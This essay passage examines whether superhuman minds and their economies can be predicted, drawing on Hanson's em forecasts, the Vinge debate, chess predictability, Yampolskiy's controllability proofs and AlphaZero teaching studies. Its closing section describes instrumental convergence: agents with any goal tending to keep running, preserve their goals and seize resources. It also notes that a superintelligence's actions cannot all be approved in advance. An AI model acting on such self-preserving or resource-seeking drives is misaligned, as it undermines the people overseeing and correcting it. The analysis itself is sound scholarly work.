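The forecast also depends on governments allowing the copying. Hanson agreed in the Gizmodo interview that minimum-wage laws could force wages up, but in the 2008 essay he argued that a ban without harsh worldwide enforcement would merely create a black market in cheap workers. That is a fair point, since software crosses borders easily, but his own scenario puts most ems in a few dense cities full of computers and cooling pipes, which should be fairly easy to find, tax and regulate.

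Human workers could not live on an em's wage. Hanson still expects humans as a group to grow rich, because they would start out owning all the capital. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and he said in the talk that they would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand.

### Growth

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Factories can turn out machines much faster than that, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. In the formula above, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Ems would remove this limit because factories could make the workers too.

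Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after automation reaches the vast majority of an economy's "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. This is a good reason to doubt that partial automation would bring explosive growth. The argument is weaker against Hanson, who assumes workers who can do almost anything a person can.

Hanson has estimated the speed of em growth in several ways, and the results do not agree very well. The best-known estimate is based on human history, which he divides into eras of fairly steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

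| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 to 1,000 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |
| Ems, as projected | about a month | not known |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry. If the next change speeds up growth by a factor within that range, the new doubling time will be between three weeks and three months. The 2008 essay gives a week to a month, which is shorter than its own multiples imply, and the book gives a few weeks or months. Two transitions are very little evidence, and the book describes these as "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points".

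A second estimate comes from manufacturing, and has the advantage of not depending on ancient history. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson says that today's machine shops and factories need about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. An economy whose workers also came out of factories might double about that fast. But he also mentions old designs for systems that would have taken 6 to 12 months to copy themselves almost completely.

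The third estimate comes from a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Hanson chose cautious settings and found that the economy's doubling time would fall from 16 years to 18 months. Nearly all of the increase in growth comes from his assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If they halved every four years, the same formula would give a doubling time of about 2.8 years, and if they stopped falling, growth would return to roughly its old rate. A variation in which technology improves with experience can produce growth that accelerates without limit. So standard growth theory supports a big acceleration, but whether it supports monthly doubling depends heavily on the settings.

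The paper also mentions a projection from past trends, with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That has not happened yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, asked academic economists, AI company employees and three other groups about the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in 28 years. The survey was not about ems, so it doesn't contradict Hanson's conditional forecast, but it suggests that his starting assumption, rather than his economics, makes his conclusions so unusual.

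If the economy doubled every month for two years, it would end up about 17 million times as large. People now use about one nine-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, it would exceed all that sunlight after about 13 months. Output could grow faster than energy use, since ems need no food or heated houses and computers may become more efficient, but at some point in those two years the economy would probably have to change qualitatively.

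The same two years would feel like about 2,000 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed. A month would feel like 83 years, so the economy would seem to the typical em to grow more slowly than ours seems to us. Hanson thinks ems could spend a century-long career in one line of work without much retraining. This bears on Vinge's argument from acceleration, because the ems, whose behaviour Hanson is trying to predict, would not find the pace bewildering, as a human onlooker would. He also expects the growth to come more from additional ems than from new inventions.

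### How sure Hanson is, and where he stops

Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold. Slate Star Codex's review quotes him as expecting at least 10 percent overall, but when he later quoted the same passage on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that figure was 5 percent. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply that he gave the assumptions between a one in six and a one in three chance of holding. He put the odds that the whole forecast is accurate at less than one in a thousand. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that any scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves a book.

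These claims are modest, but they still conflict with Vinge's strong claim. They would be hard to score because Hanson doesn't say how to count situations, or how much an analysis must help before it counts as useful.

He later became much more confident, raising his unconditional estimate to 80 percent in the same blog post and offering to bet at even odds. He had come to think that mental work is so varied that ordinary software would take it over gradually, leaving plenty of jobs for ems whenever they arrived. He thought the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of the world's income. But the bet he proposed covers only what happens after an em becomes as cheap as the median human worker. If that never happens, nobody wins, so the 80 percent is less unconditional than he suggests.

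It also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Hanson asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. He concluded that ordinary AI would need another two to four centuries to get there. Progress since then makes that estimate look far too long. If AI built from scratch does nearly all mental work by the time anyone can scan a brain, ems may have few jobs to take, and 80 percent seems much too high.

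Hanson has since allowed for this possibility. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a restatement in which he still expects that, if past trends continue, the economy will start doubling every few months or faster within the next few centuries. But he now says this change might come from AI in "more alien forms" than emulations. His argument about growth would still apply in that case, but most of what he says about friendship, marriage and careers would not. He has not given up on ems, though. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, lists a recording of his talk at its 2026 event in Puerto Rico under the book's title, *The Age of EM*.

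Hanson has been consistent about where his forecast ends. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the em era might last only a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what". He bases this limit on the same pattern as the growth rates. Each era so far has lasted seven to ten doublings, and ten doublings at one a month take less than a year. Vinge expected the unimaginable world to follow within a few years of the first superhuman minds, so the two limits are close in calendar time. Hanson's extra year or two matters mainly because so many lives would be lived in it.

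In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked for clues about what might follow the em era. He observed that each past era produced a pair of innovations in calculating and communicating around its middle. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed the computer and the telegraph. Ems might likewise invent a better language for expressing the states of their own brains, which might lead to another era. He called this crude speculation from three data points.

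Hanson is more willing to describe the very distant future. He argues in *The Age of Em* that growth could not continue at the last century's rates for another million years, because the universe could not hold the result, so innovation must slow almost to nothing. Population should rise until most creatures live near subsistence, unless some government comes to control reproduction everywhere, and the speed of light should keep distant cultures apart. These forecasts rely on physics and natural selection, so he can make them without knowing what the creatures are like. Hanson therefore forecasts the first year or two after ems arrive and the very long run, but says almost nothing about the time in between.

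### Fast copies of human minds

Hanson's ems are largely what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. The fastest would think a million times faster than we do, which is also how much faster Vinge's prisoner thinks than his jailers. Ems would be exceptional people, because employers would choose the few hundred or thousand most productive humans to copy. Hanson compares them to Olympic medallists and heads of state, but social scientists can already study such people.

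Copying would still let ems do things that no human has done. In one of Hanson's examples, a president wants to invade a country for reasons that must remain secret, and a citizen doesn't trust him. They each make a copy, and the two copies go into a sealed safe, where the president's copy explains the reasons. Only a yes or no from the citizen's copy leaves the safe. The arrangement is strange, but a reader can follow it easily because both parties want what people ordinarily want and reason as people do.

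That would change if somebody learned to redesign the minds. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex thought employers would quickly learn to keep ems permanently focused, or to control their sense of reward, until little about them was recognisably human. Hanson assumes that only a few small changes would be possible. In 1994 he expected the upload era to end when engineers built human-level AI at a competitive cost, or when people understood brains well enough to merge copies or split off parts of them. "It seems particularly hard to project beyond this point," he wrote. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to merge and split, so the point beyond which Hanson found forecasting particularly hard is close to Vinge's singularity.

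In a comment that Hanson quoted on his blog, Vinge praised the 2008 essay's "spectacular insights". He thought Hanson had reached them by concentrating on economics, which avoided much of the "distracting weirdness", although some of it appeared in the later part of the essay. Vinge had been writing about this weirdness since 1983, because his main subject was what minds might become once someone or something could improve on the human design.

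## Can a lesser mind predict or understand a greater one?

Vinge liked to explain why superhuman minds would baffle us by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. He said that if someone brought Twain to 1997 in a time machine, they could explain in a day or two how the world worked, and Twain would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought people could understand the changes that technical progress had brought so far, as Twain could, but would be as lost as the goldfish in a world with superhuman minds.

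The year in the story helps to trace it. Max More's tribute *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes the passage without giving its source, but mentions that More's wife, Natasha Vita-More, interviewed Vinge in 1997. Hanson was quoting the words "permanently clueless" by 1998, so they very probably come from that interview. Vinge kept using the comparison. In the 2008 interview that David Orban published, also under the title *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand the conversation they were having. He told Lightspeed the story again in 2012, with Twain arriving in the twenty-first century.

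Twain does well in this story because he has a guide. Without the time machine, he could have predicted very little of 1997, although he was capable of understanding all of it. So a person may be able to understand a world without being able to forecast it.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate, argued that we might predict some of what superhuman minds do without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He compared this to how insects deal with humans. A butterfly has nothing we would call understanding, but it flies away from large animals, which is sensible because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have benefited even more from us. Finney thought of insects' instincts as a crude model of the world that gets right the few facts about humans that matter to them.

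Finney's insects, however, had a great advantage over a forecaster. Natural selection shaped their instincts over countless generations, many of them spent near people, by killing the insects whose instincts were wrong. Nobody has had such practice with superhuman minds. Even the insects' instincts work only while people keep behaving as before, so they did not prepare insects for DDT.

### Why the goldfish fails

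Vinge's goldfish comparison depends on ranking all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assuming that none can understand a creature much higher up. Hanson disagreed in 1998, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract. They can't explain goldfish either, so our distance above them has little to do with it.

Humans, by contrast, have general language. Hanson pointed out that the best theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. He classed people as general and goldfish as restricted. He thought that how well a general mind can understand another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds in general, and that people already know a good deal from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. As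 an example, he said researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

He also wrote that even very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail. This example is less convincing, because a program can store a fact or carry out an instruction without understanding it in the sense that Twain would understand 1997.

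Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians list, also set out what someone must believe to think that humans will be unable to understand superhuman minds. He argued that people can already imagine a "zoo of possible minds", with various strengths and weaknesses, and can work out which kinds someone might want to build. Someone who expects incomprehensible minds must believe that long before the world has filled this zoo, it will start producing creatures that nobody can now imagine, and that these will be the ones that matter. They must also believe that the sciences of mind have missed the most important concepts because humans cannot grasp them. Hanson found this hard to accept. He granted that nobody could work out how all these minds would interact, but he thought this meant only that our view of the future fades gradually into fog, as it always has.

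This is a good argument against an absolute barrier to understanding, but it gives less support to forecasting. Hanson allowed that the best account of the most competitive new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw no reason why someone could not explain them to us. In 1890, physicists had a mature science of matter but no quantum mechanics. A visitor could have taught it to them, just as one could have taught Twain about 1997, and many of them did learn it later. But anything they said in 1890 about the inside of an atom was likely to be wrong.

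Vinge had no decisive argument against Hanson's view, only some points that inclined him the other way. He acknowledged that several of them rested on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, especially on analogies with distributed systems, in which many linked computers share the work. Those points are therefore reasons to expect trouble understanding one sort of superhuman mind, but they would not apply to a single human-like mind that only ran faster. Vinge had also already granted that even a vast mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person.

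His later comparisons have the same weakness as the goldfish comparison. He told Lightspeed that he understood the fertilised egg he grew from as well as it had understood itself, but doubted that it understood him very well. An egg understands nothing, so Hanson's reply works here too.

A small child would have been a better example for Vinge. Most four-year-olds can talk about things that aren't in front of them, so they have the general language that Hanson thinks is what matters, but nobody can explain a mortgage to them in a day or two. They will understand one when they are older, partly because they will have learned more and partly because their brains will have matured. If a mind that stayed four forever could come to understand a mortgage with enough patient teaching, Hanson is right. If it could not, there are different levels of understanding among minds with general language,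 and ours may not be the highest.

### Universal explainers, with limited memory and time

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that human beings are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time, so no computer is more general than a laptop, although many are faster. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way. On this view, a superhuman mind could surpass us only in speed and memory, and people can extend both by writing things down and using machines.

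Damien Sullivan, another member of the Extropians list, had made a similar point in the message Hanson was answering. People often use the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation, to argue that AI is possible. Sullivan complained that they then imagine an AI that does something such a computer can't. Hanson agreed, writing that humans may be slow, with limited and unreliable memories, but "given enough of us and enough time" we can understand just about anything important.

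Deep Blue's chess program was a list of definite steps, so a person with a pencil could in principle follow it. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, without sleep, a person would need more than six years to repeat one second of its work, and about 1,100 years to repeat a three-minute search for one move. She would then have the right move but might still not know why it was good, because following the steps of a calculation doesn't necessarily explain its result. Deutsch's analogy is weak for the same reason. Computer scientists can prove that general-purpose computers are universal, but nobody has proved the same about people's ability to explain things.

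More people would help with some kinds of work. Suppose a superhuman mind wrote an explanation a trillion words long. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to finish it, but 23,000 readers could divide it up and finish in a year. Hanson relied on this kind of teamwork when he argued that limits on what one person can handle are not limits on humanity. Sullivan remarked in the 1998 debate that he had heard no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet airlines fly them safely. But a team can build an aircraft because engineers designed it in parts that different people can understand separately. If the trillion-word explanation made sense only to a mind that held all of it at once, each of the 23,000 readers would know the text of their own share, but none of them would understand the explanation.

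Time limits also constrain prediction more than understanding. A historian can usefully spend 40 years learning to understand a four-year war, but a forecast of that war is useless unless it is finished before the events it predicts. Universality therefore gives much more support to the claim that humans could eventually understand a superhuman society than to the claim that they could predict one.

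Deutsch thinks people can understand anything, but he also argues that nobody can foretell the future growth of knowledge, because saying now what someone will discover in 50 years would mean discovering it now. He calls the attempt prophecy, as opposed to prediction. So he rejects Vinge's reason for pessimism but reaches a similar conclusion about any forecast that depends on new discoveries. His argument applies even if all future scientists are human, though superhuman scientists would make the problem worse by discovering things faster.

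### Predicting a move and predicting a result

According to the MIRI essay, the strong claim of the event horizon school is that nobody can predict a smarter mind. The argument is that a person who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves herself, and so would play chess as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must therefore sometimes fail to predict its moves.

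The argument is sound, and it applies to the people who built the machine. The LessWrong reference page *Vingean uncertainty* explains that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves in order to create a player better than themselves. But they still knew how it searched through possible lines of play and that it would try to win.

Yudkowsky bases his reply to the strong claim on this second kind of knowledge. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would pick the one that looked best to him, so his guesses would be the same for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and this belief must be about something. He concludes that it is a prediction about how the game will end.

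His other example is a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict whether his friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they started, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

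Chess players have a formula that puts numbers on this. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score E depends on D, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With a lead of 800 points, −D/400 is −2, and 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating lead (D) | Expected score (E) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
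| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Someone who barely knows the rules can use this table to expect a player who is 800 points ahead to take about 99 points from a match of 100 games, without being able to predict the moves. Even if she guessed each move correctly half the time, which would be very good for a beginner, her chance of getting 40 in a row right would be one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

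Someone can know little about each step and still know a lot about where the steps lead. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue, which picks its legal moves at random. Suppose a beginner is playing Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves, and she gives each a 5 percent chance because she has no idea which it will choose. Her forecast would be the same if she were playing RandomBlue, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks terrible, it probably is terrible, whereas if Deep Blue makes one, she should suspect that she has missed something.

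When the beginner guesses each move separately, she leaves out the most useful thing she knows, which is that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win. If she had unlimited time to calculate, she could work out which moves those were, and she would then know as much about the moves as about the result.

The strong claim therefore fails as the event horizon school states it. "We can't predict what a superhuman mind will do" doesn't imply that "the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable". In the chess case, the observer becomes more certain of the result as the stronger player pulls further ahead.

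### When nobody knows the goal

Chess suits Yudkowsky's argument unusually well, because the rules define winning and both players normally want to win. But a father teaching his daughter to play may lose on purpose so that she enjoys the game. Anyone who predicted the result from his rating would be wrong with great confidence. Yudkowsky states this condition in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he writes that the result is predictable because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals.

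The formula also needs a rating, and ratings come from games already played. No equivalent record could exist for the first strongly superhuman mind. Many of the activities that make up a society, such as governing or raising children, don't even have an agreed way to score performance.

A society of such minds is harder to forecast because the table gives confident predictions only when the players are badly mismatched. Two copies of Deep Blue have equal ratings, so the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5. If superhuman minds compete mostly with one another, knowing that all of them are extremely able gives us almost no basis for predicting which will come out ahead. The reasoning does support a confident forecast that a human who competes against one of them at something it wants to win will lose. That forecast is important, but we can infer little from it about how the winners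 will live.

When agents with different goals share control, the result may also be one that none of them wanted. If two friends grab the steering wheel, one trying to reach the airport and the other the beach, the car may end up in a ditch, however well each of them drives. A passenger who doesn't know what either friend wants can't even list the likely destinations. Economists usually model competing agents by assuming rational self-interest, but it would take a separate argument to show that this assumption suits superhuman minds.

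It may not even be clear what the agents are. Vinge told Lightspeed about a scenario he called "Digital Gaia", in which the small networked processors inside everyday objects worldwide together become intelligent. He considered it the most alien of his routes to the singularity and compared it to animism, the belief that places and things have spirits. He said that if "the world woke up", much of our common sense about it would no longer hold. A forecaster treating Digital Gaia like Kasparov would have to decide whether it was one player or billions, and whether it was trying to do anything.

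Some forecasts don't require knowing an agent's final goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they can guess from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently. Minds with very different aims may all want energy, so a forecaster can expect them to gather it. Bostrom made this kind of prediction in 1998 when he wrote that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

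Bostrom also proposed a way to work out a superintelligence's goals. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, and so should be able to influence its values. If its makers avoid serious mistakes, he argued, it will share their values and have enough power to rearrange the world to suit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people at the time are likely to hold and work out what world each would lead to. Bostrom compared these possible futures to a small number of tracks, each of which events would follow to the end once they were on it.

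This move is ingenious because it replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about human beings, whom we know much better. But it makes two large assumptions: that the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and that one set of values wins. Even then, as Bostrom recognised, the forecast might be hard to complete. If we knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we still would not know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

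Greater ability makes results more predictable only where ability can affect them. It can't do much in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a superhuman player would draw with any careful ten-year-old because both already know the best play. It also can't do much in processes that no mind can control for long. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the machine's round disks. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. If a superhuman mind initially knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, its uncertainty would by then be as large as a disk, and it could not predict where the ball would go next.

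A superhuman mind would have little advantage over us on some matters. If a colony's success depended on the weather a year ahead, neither we nor its superhuman founders could do much better than consult the averages. The Deep Blue argument matters most where a better mind can find better moves, in problems harder than noughts and crosses but more predictable than pinball. Most of politics, business and science probably falls there, though all three also contain a fair amount that is as unpredictable as pinball.

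### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the argument about predicting smarter minds into what he calls an impossibility result. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he says it is impossible to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even for someone who knows its ultimate goals.

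His later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. The person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

This extends the Deep Blue argument from chess to everything, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The proof leaves out time. Someone who took 1,100 years to work out each of Deep Blue's moves could predict them all and still lose every game played with a clock, so accurate prediction wouldn't make her its equal in practice. The theorem also rules out only consistent prediction. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will say that two plus two is four, and a person who predicted 99 of every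 100 of its decisions correctly would not contradict the theorem. But the one she missed could be the decision that matters, since a single unexpected move can settle a game of chess.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* states that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible. Nielsen counts anything better than random as a forecast, so the proof is compatible with every forecast in Hanson's book. The paper adds that the limits on such analysis will be particularly severe for generally intelligent systems in novel domains. This is plausible, but it is a claim about degree and does not follow from the proof.

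Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that how much surprise to expect is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This is a reasonable guess for individual moves, but under the chess formula, results become easier to predict as the gap between the players' ratings grows. A bet on the winner is no better than a coin toss when the players are equal, but a bet on the stronger player will rarely lose when the lead is 800 points.

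The proof matters a lot to an engineer who wants to approve all of a machine's actions in advance, because it means she can't list them completely. It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether wages will fall.

### Learning from better players and provers

Experiments can partly test whether humans can understand what a superhuman mind knows, because machines have been better than people in some narrow fields for years. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to chess players and teach them to people.

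AlphaZero can't explain how it plays chess, so Schut and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They discarded ideas that a second program could not learn from examples and ideas that already appeared in human play. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions of the same kind, and finally attempted new ones. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's choices. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but that is "not beyond human grasp".

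This is encouraging for Hanson. The grandmasters behaved like Twain and not like goldfish, although AlphaZero had no language and wasn't designed to explain its play. But four people are a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar type of puzzle. A bigger limitation is that the researchers kept only ideas that another program could learn, so the experiment shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, and on most subjects a forecaster's expertise is closer to the club player's.

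The lesson helped the grandmasters understand AlphaZero better, but it did not allow them to predict its moves in general. If it had, they would have become as strong as AlphaZero, by the same argument that applied to Deep Blue.

Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof is supposed to give reasons. Vinge's mild claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" is partly about how well mathematicians will be able to follow proofs that AI systems write.

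Mathematicians might understand an AI's proof to different degrees. They can know what a theorem says, be sure that it is true, or see why it is true. Long before AI could write proofs, they sometimes had one of these without the others. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. People understood the theorem and the plan of the proof, but nobody could check every case by hand, and some mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave them so little insight. Appel and Haken had devised the plan themselves, but when an AI writes the whole proof, the plan may be new to everyone who reads it.

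If specialists can learn such a proof and teach it to their students, they are in Twain's position, and progress is as understandable as it ever was. If they can only have a program check that each step follows from the last, they are somewhere between Twain and the goldfish. Unlike the goldfish, they know that the theorem is true and can build on it, but they don't know why it is true. The mild claim describes this middle position well, but the strong claim does not, because people in this position can still use the result and even predict some of its consequences.

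How much people can understand also depends on who chose the question. When people pose a problem and an AI solves it, they know what an answer would mean before they have one. Superhuman mathematicians working for their own purposes might choose questions that no human can state, and people would then lack even the first degree of understanding. The speed of AI research could become an obstacle sooner. If a specialist needs a year to absorb a major proof and AI systems produce ten a year in her field, she falls nine proofs further behind every year, even if she could have understood any one of them.

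## Does economics hold when the agents are not like us?

Economists may be able to predict how much electricity a superhuman mind will buy even if they cannot follow its proofs, because they rarely try to follow anyone's thoughts. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that even shoppers who buy at random obey the law of demand, buying less of a good on average when its price rises. Suppose each shopper has 100 dollars and splits it randomly between bread and cheese. On average they spend 50 dollars on bread, which buys 25 loaves at 2 dollars each or 12.5 loaves at 4 dollars. Bread sales halve when the price doubles, although no shopper has paid any attention to the price. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in an experimental market with computer programs that made random offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs achieved nearly all the possible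 gains from trade.

Results like these are the best reason to hope that economics will apply to minds unlike ours. But they require little knowledge of the minds only because they assume a lot about the surroundings. Becker's shoppers have fixed budgets and can't steal. An economic forecast usually assumes that things are scarce, agents compete and the unsuccessful lose ground, each agent has fairly stable aims, agents are separate and countable, and somebody enforces property and contracts.

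| Assumption | Ems | Minds built from scratch | Selves that merge and split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Competition and selection | Holds if there are many owners | Holds unless one mind dominates | Holds for methods more than for minds |
| Stable aims | Mostly holds, but depends on who is copied | May hold, but the aims are hard to know | Aims can change with every merger |
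| Separate selves | Strained by copying | Depends on the design | Fails |
| Property and contract | Depends on the law | Doubtful if one party is far stronger | Needs new rules about who owes what |

### Which assumptions survive

Scarcity is the safest assumption, because it rests on physics. Computing capacity that is running a copy of a lawyer can't run a copy of a surgeon at the same time, so somebody has to choose. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on automation and growth, includes the constraint that the computing power used across all tasks cannot exceed the total supply. But a forecaster can know that something will be scarce without knowing what. Ems would make skilled labour plentiful, for example, but cooling water might become scarce.

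Selection can make an industry efficient even if its managers have poor judgement. If a hundred firms choose their methods by drawing lots, the ones that happen to draw cheap methods will grow, the others will go bankrupt, and after a few years the industry will look well managed. This argument doesn't depend on how managers think, so it also applies to ems and to minds built from scratch. But it does require many independent competitors. A single mind that controlled everything would still face trade-offs, but it would have nobody to trade with, so there would be no prices to forecast.

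Ems would start with human aims. For minds built from scratch, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes one way in which economic theory fits well and one in which it fits badly. Engineers commonly describe an AI agent as something that chooses actions over time to get the best score it can, and their standard mathematical framework is a special case of a problem that economists already study. But engineers now make these agents by machine learning, which routinely leaves the agents' goals opaque, so an economist may know that an agent is maximizing something without knowing what it is.

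Economists take for granted that they can count agents, but ems already make this difficult. Suppose an em makes a copy of itself to spend an afternoon on a tax return, and the copy then ends. A census at three o'clock would count one more em than a census at midnight. This matters little for Hanson's wage forecast, since firms pay for work and an economist can count hours instead of agents. It matters much more for elections or income per head.

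Economic reasoning can work even without property rights, though the forecasts change completely. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein modelled an economy they called the jungle, in which a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one. If three people each want one of three houses, the strongest takes her favourite, the next strongest takes whichever of the other two he prefers, and the weakest gets the last one. No two of them would then both agree to swap. A forecaster could work out who lives where, but would need to know how strong people are rather than how rich.

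### Selves that merge and split

The hardest case is the world of Vinge's 1996 essay, in which superhuman minds keep merging and dividing. Vinge used corporations as his model for selves that change size. In his imagined world, the minds with a clear identity are mostly those that a slow connection cuts off from the rest, and these separations keep changing. He also compared bacteria to a library with some very musty corners, because the strictly anaerobic kinds still survive in hidden places almost 2 billion years after oxygen drove them off the Earth's open surface.

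Economists have some experience with agents unlike us, because they study firms. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, and answered that doing a job inside a firm saves the trouble of finding, bargaining with and checking on outsiders. A firm grows until doing one more job itself would cost as much as paying an outsider to do it. The same reasoning suggests that minds will join when they can communicate easily and separate when they can't, and the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. A signal needs at least a ten-thousandth of a second to cross a city 30 kilometres wide. That would feel like 100 seconds to a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, so its parts at opposite ends of the city would be more like colleagues exchanging messages than two halves of a brain. Very fast minds should therefore be either small or loosely joined, whatever they think about.

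When two firms merge, the shareholders and workers are still the same people, so an economist can ask whether each of them is better off. Vinge's world has no such lasting persons. If minds A and B merge and the result later splits into C, D and E, there may be no answer to whether A gained. The assumption that A will act in its own interest then predicts nothing about what happens after the merger. The merged mind might adopt a compromise between the aims of A and B, in which case a forecaster would need the whole history of mergers to know what any present mind wants.

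Contracts have the same problem. If A had borrowed money, it is unclear who owes it now. Company law passes a firm's debts to its successor, which works because mergers are slow and somebody registers them. Minds that changed their boundaries every few seconds would need a faster system, perhaps one that attached debts to hardware or to an account. Lenders would have a reason to develop one, but nobody knows whether they would succeed.

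Some forecasts, such as total energy use, don't depend on where one self ends and another begins. Selection also still works, because a better method can spread from mind to mind, as genes for antibiotic resistance spread among bacteria. So we could expect such a society to become good at whatever its members compete over. But we couldn't forecast its wages, wealth or poverty, because those terms apply only if there are distinct individuals to be paid, rich or poor.

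### What nearly any mind would want

In 1998, Bostrom gave three examples of what people might predict about a world with superintelligence, and they require very different amounts of knowledge. His expanding wave of space colonisation requires the least, because almost any large ambition is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. It is also the only one astronomers can partly check. The forecast led Bostrom to disagree with Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations might exist but be too weird for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right, the lack of any sign of aliens means that no such wave has started near enough, or long enough ago, to reach us.

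Bostrom also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would predict some of their behaviour, but he suspected that there might not be several. His remaining example, a world shaped by its makers' values, works best if a single set of values wins. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to expect several competing superintelligences or a single winner before choosing one of his methods, and the methods don't settle that question.

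Bostrom remarked in the same commentary that a superintelligence could in principle have the sole goal of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. Later writers argued that we could predict quite a lot even about that machine. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, an idea that Bostrom later named the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine designed to make benches and one designed to cure every disease will both do better if they keep running, keep their present goals, think more clearly and control more resources.

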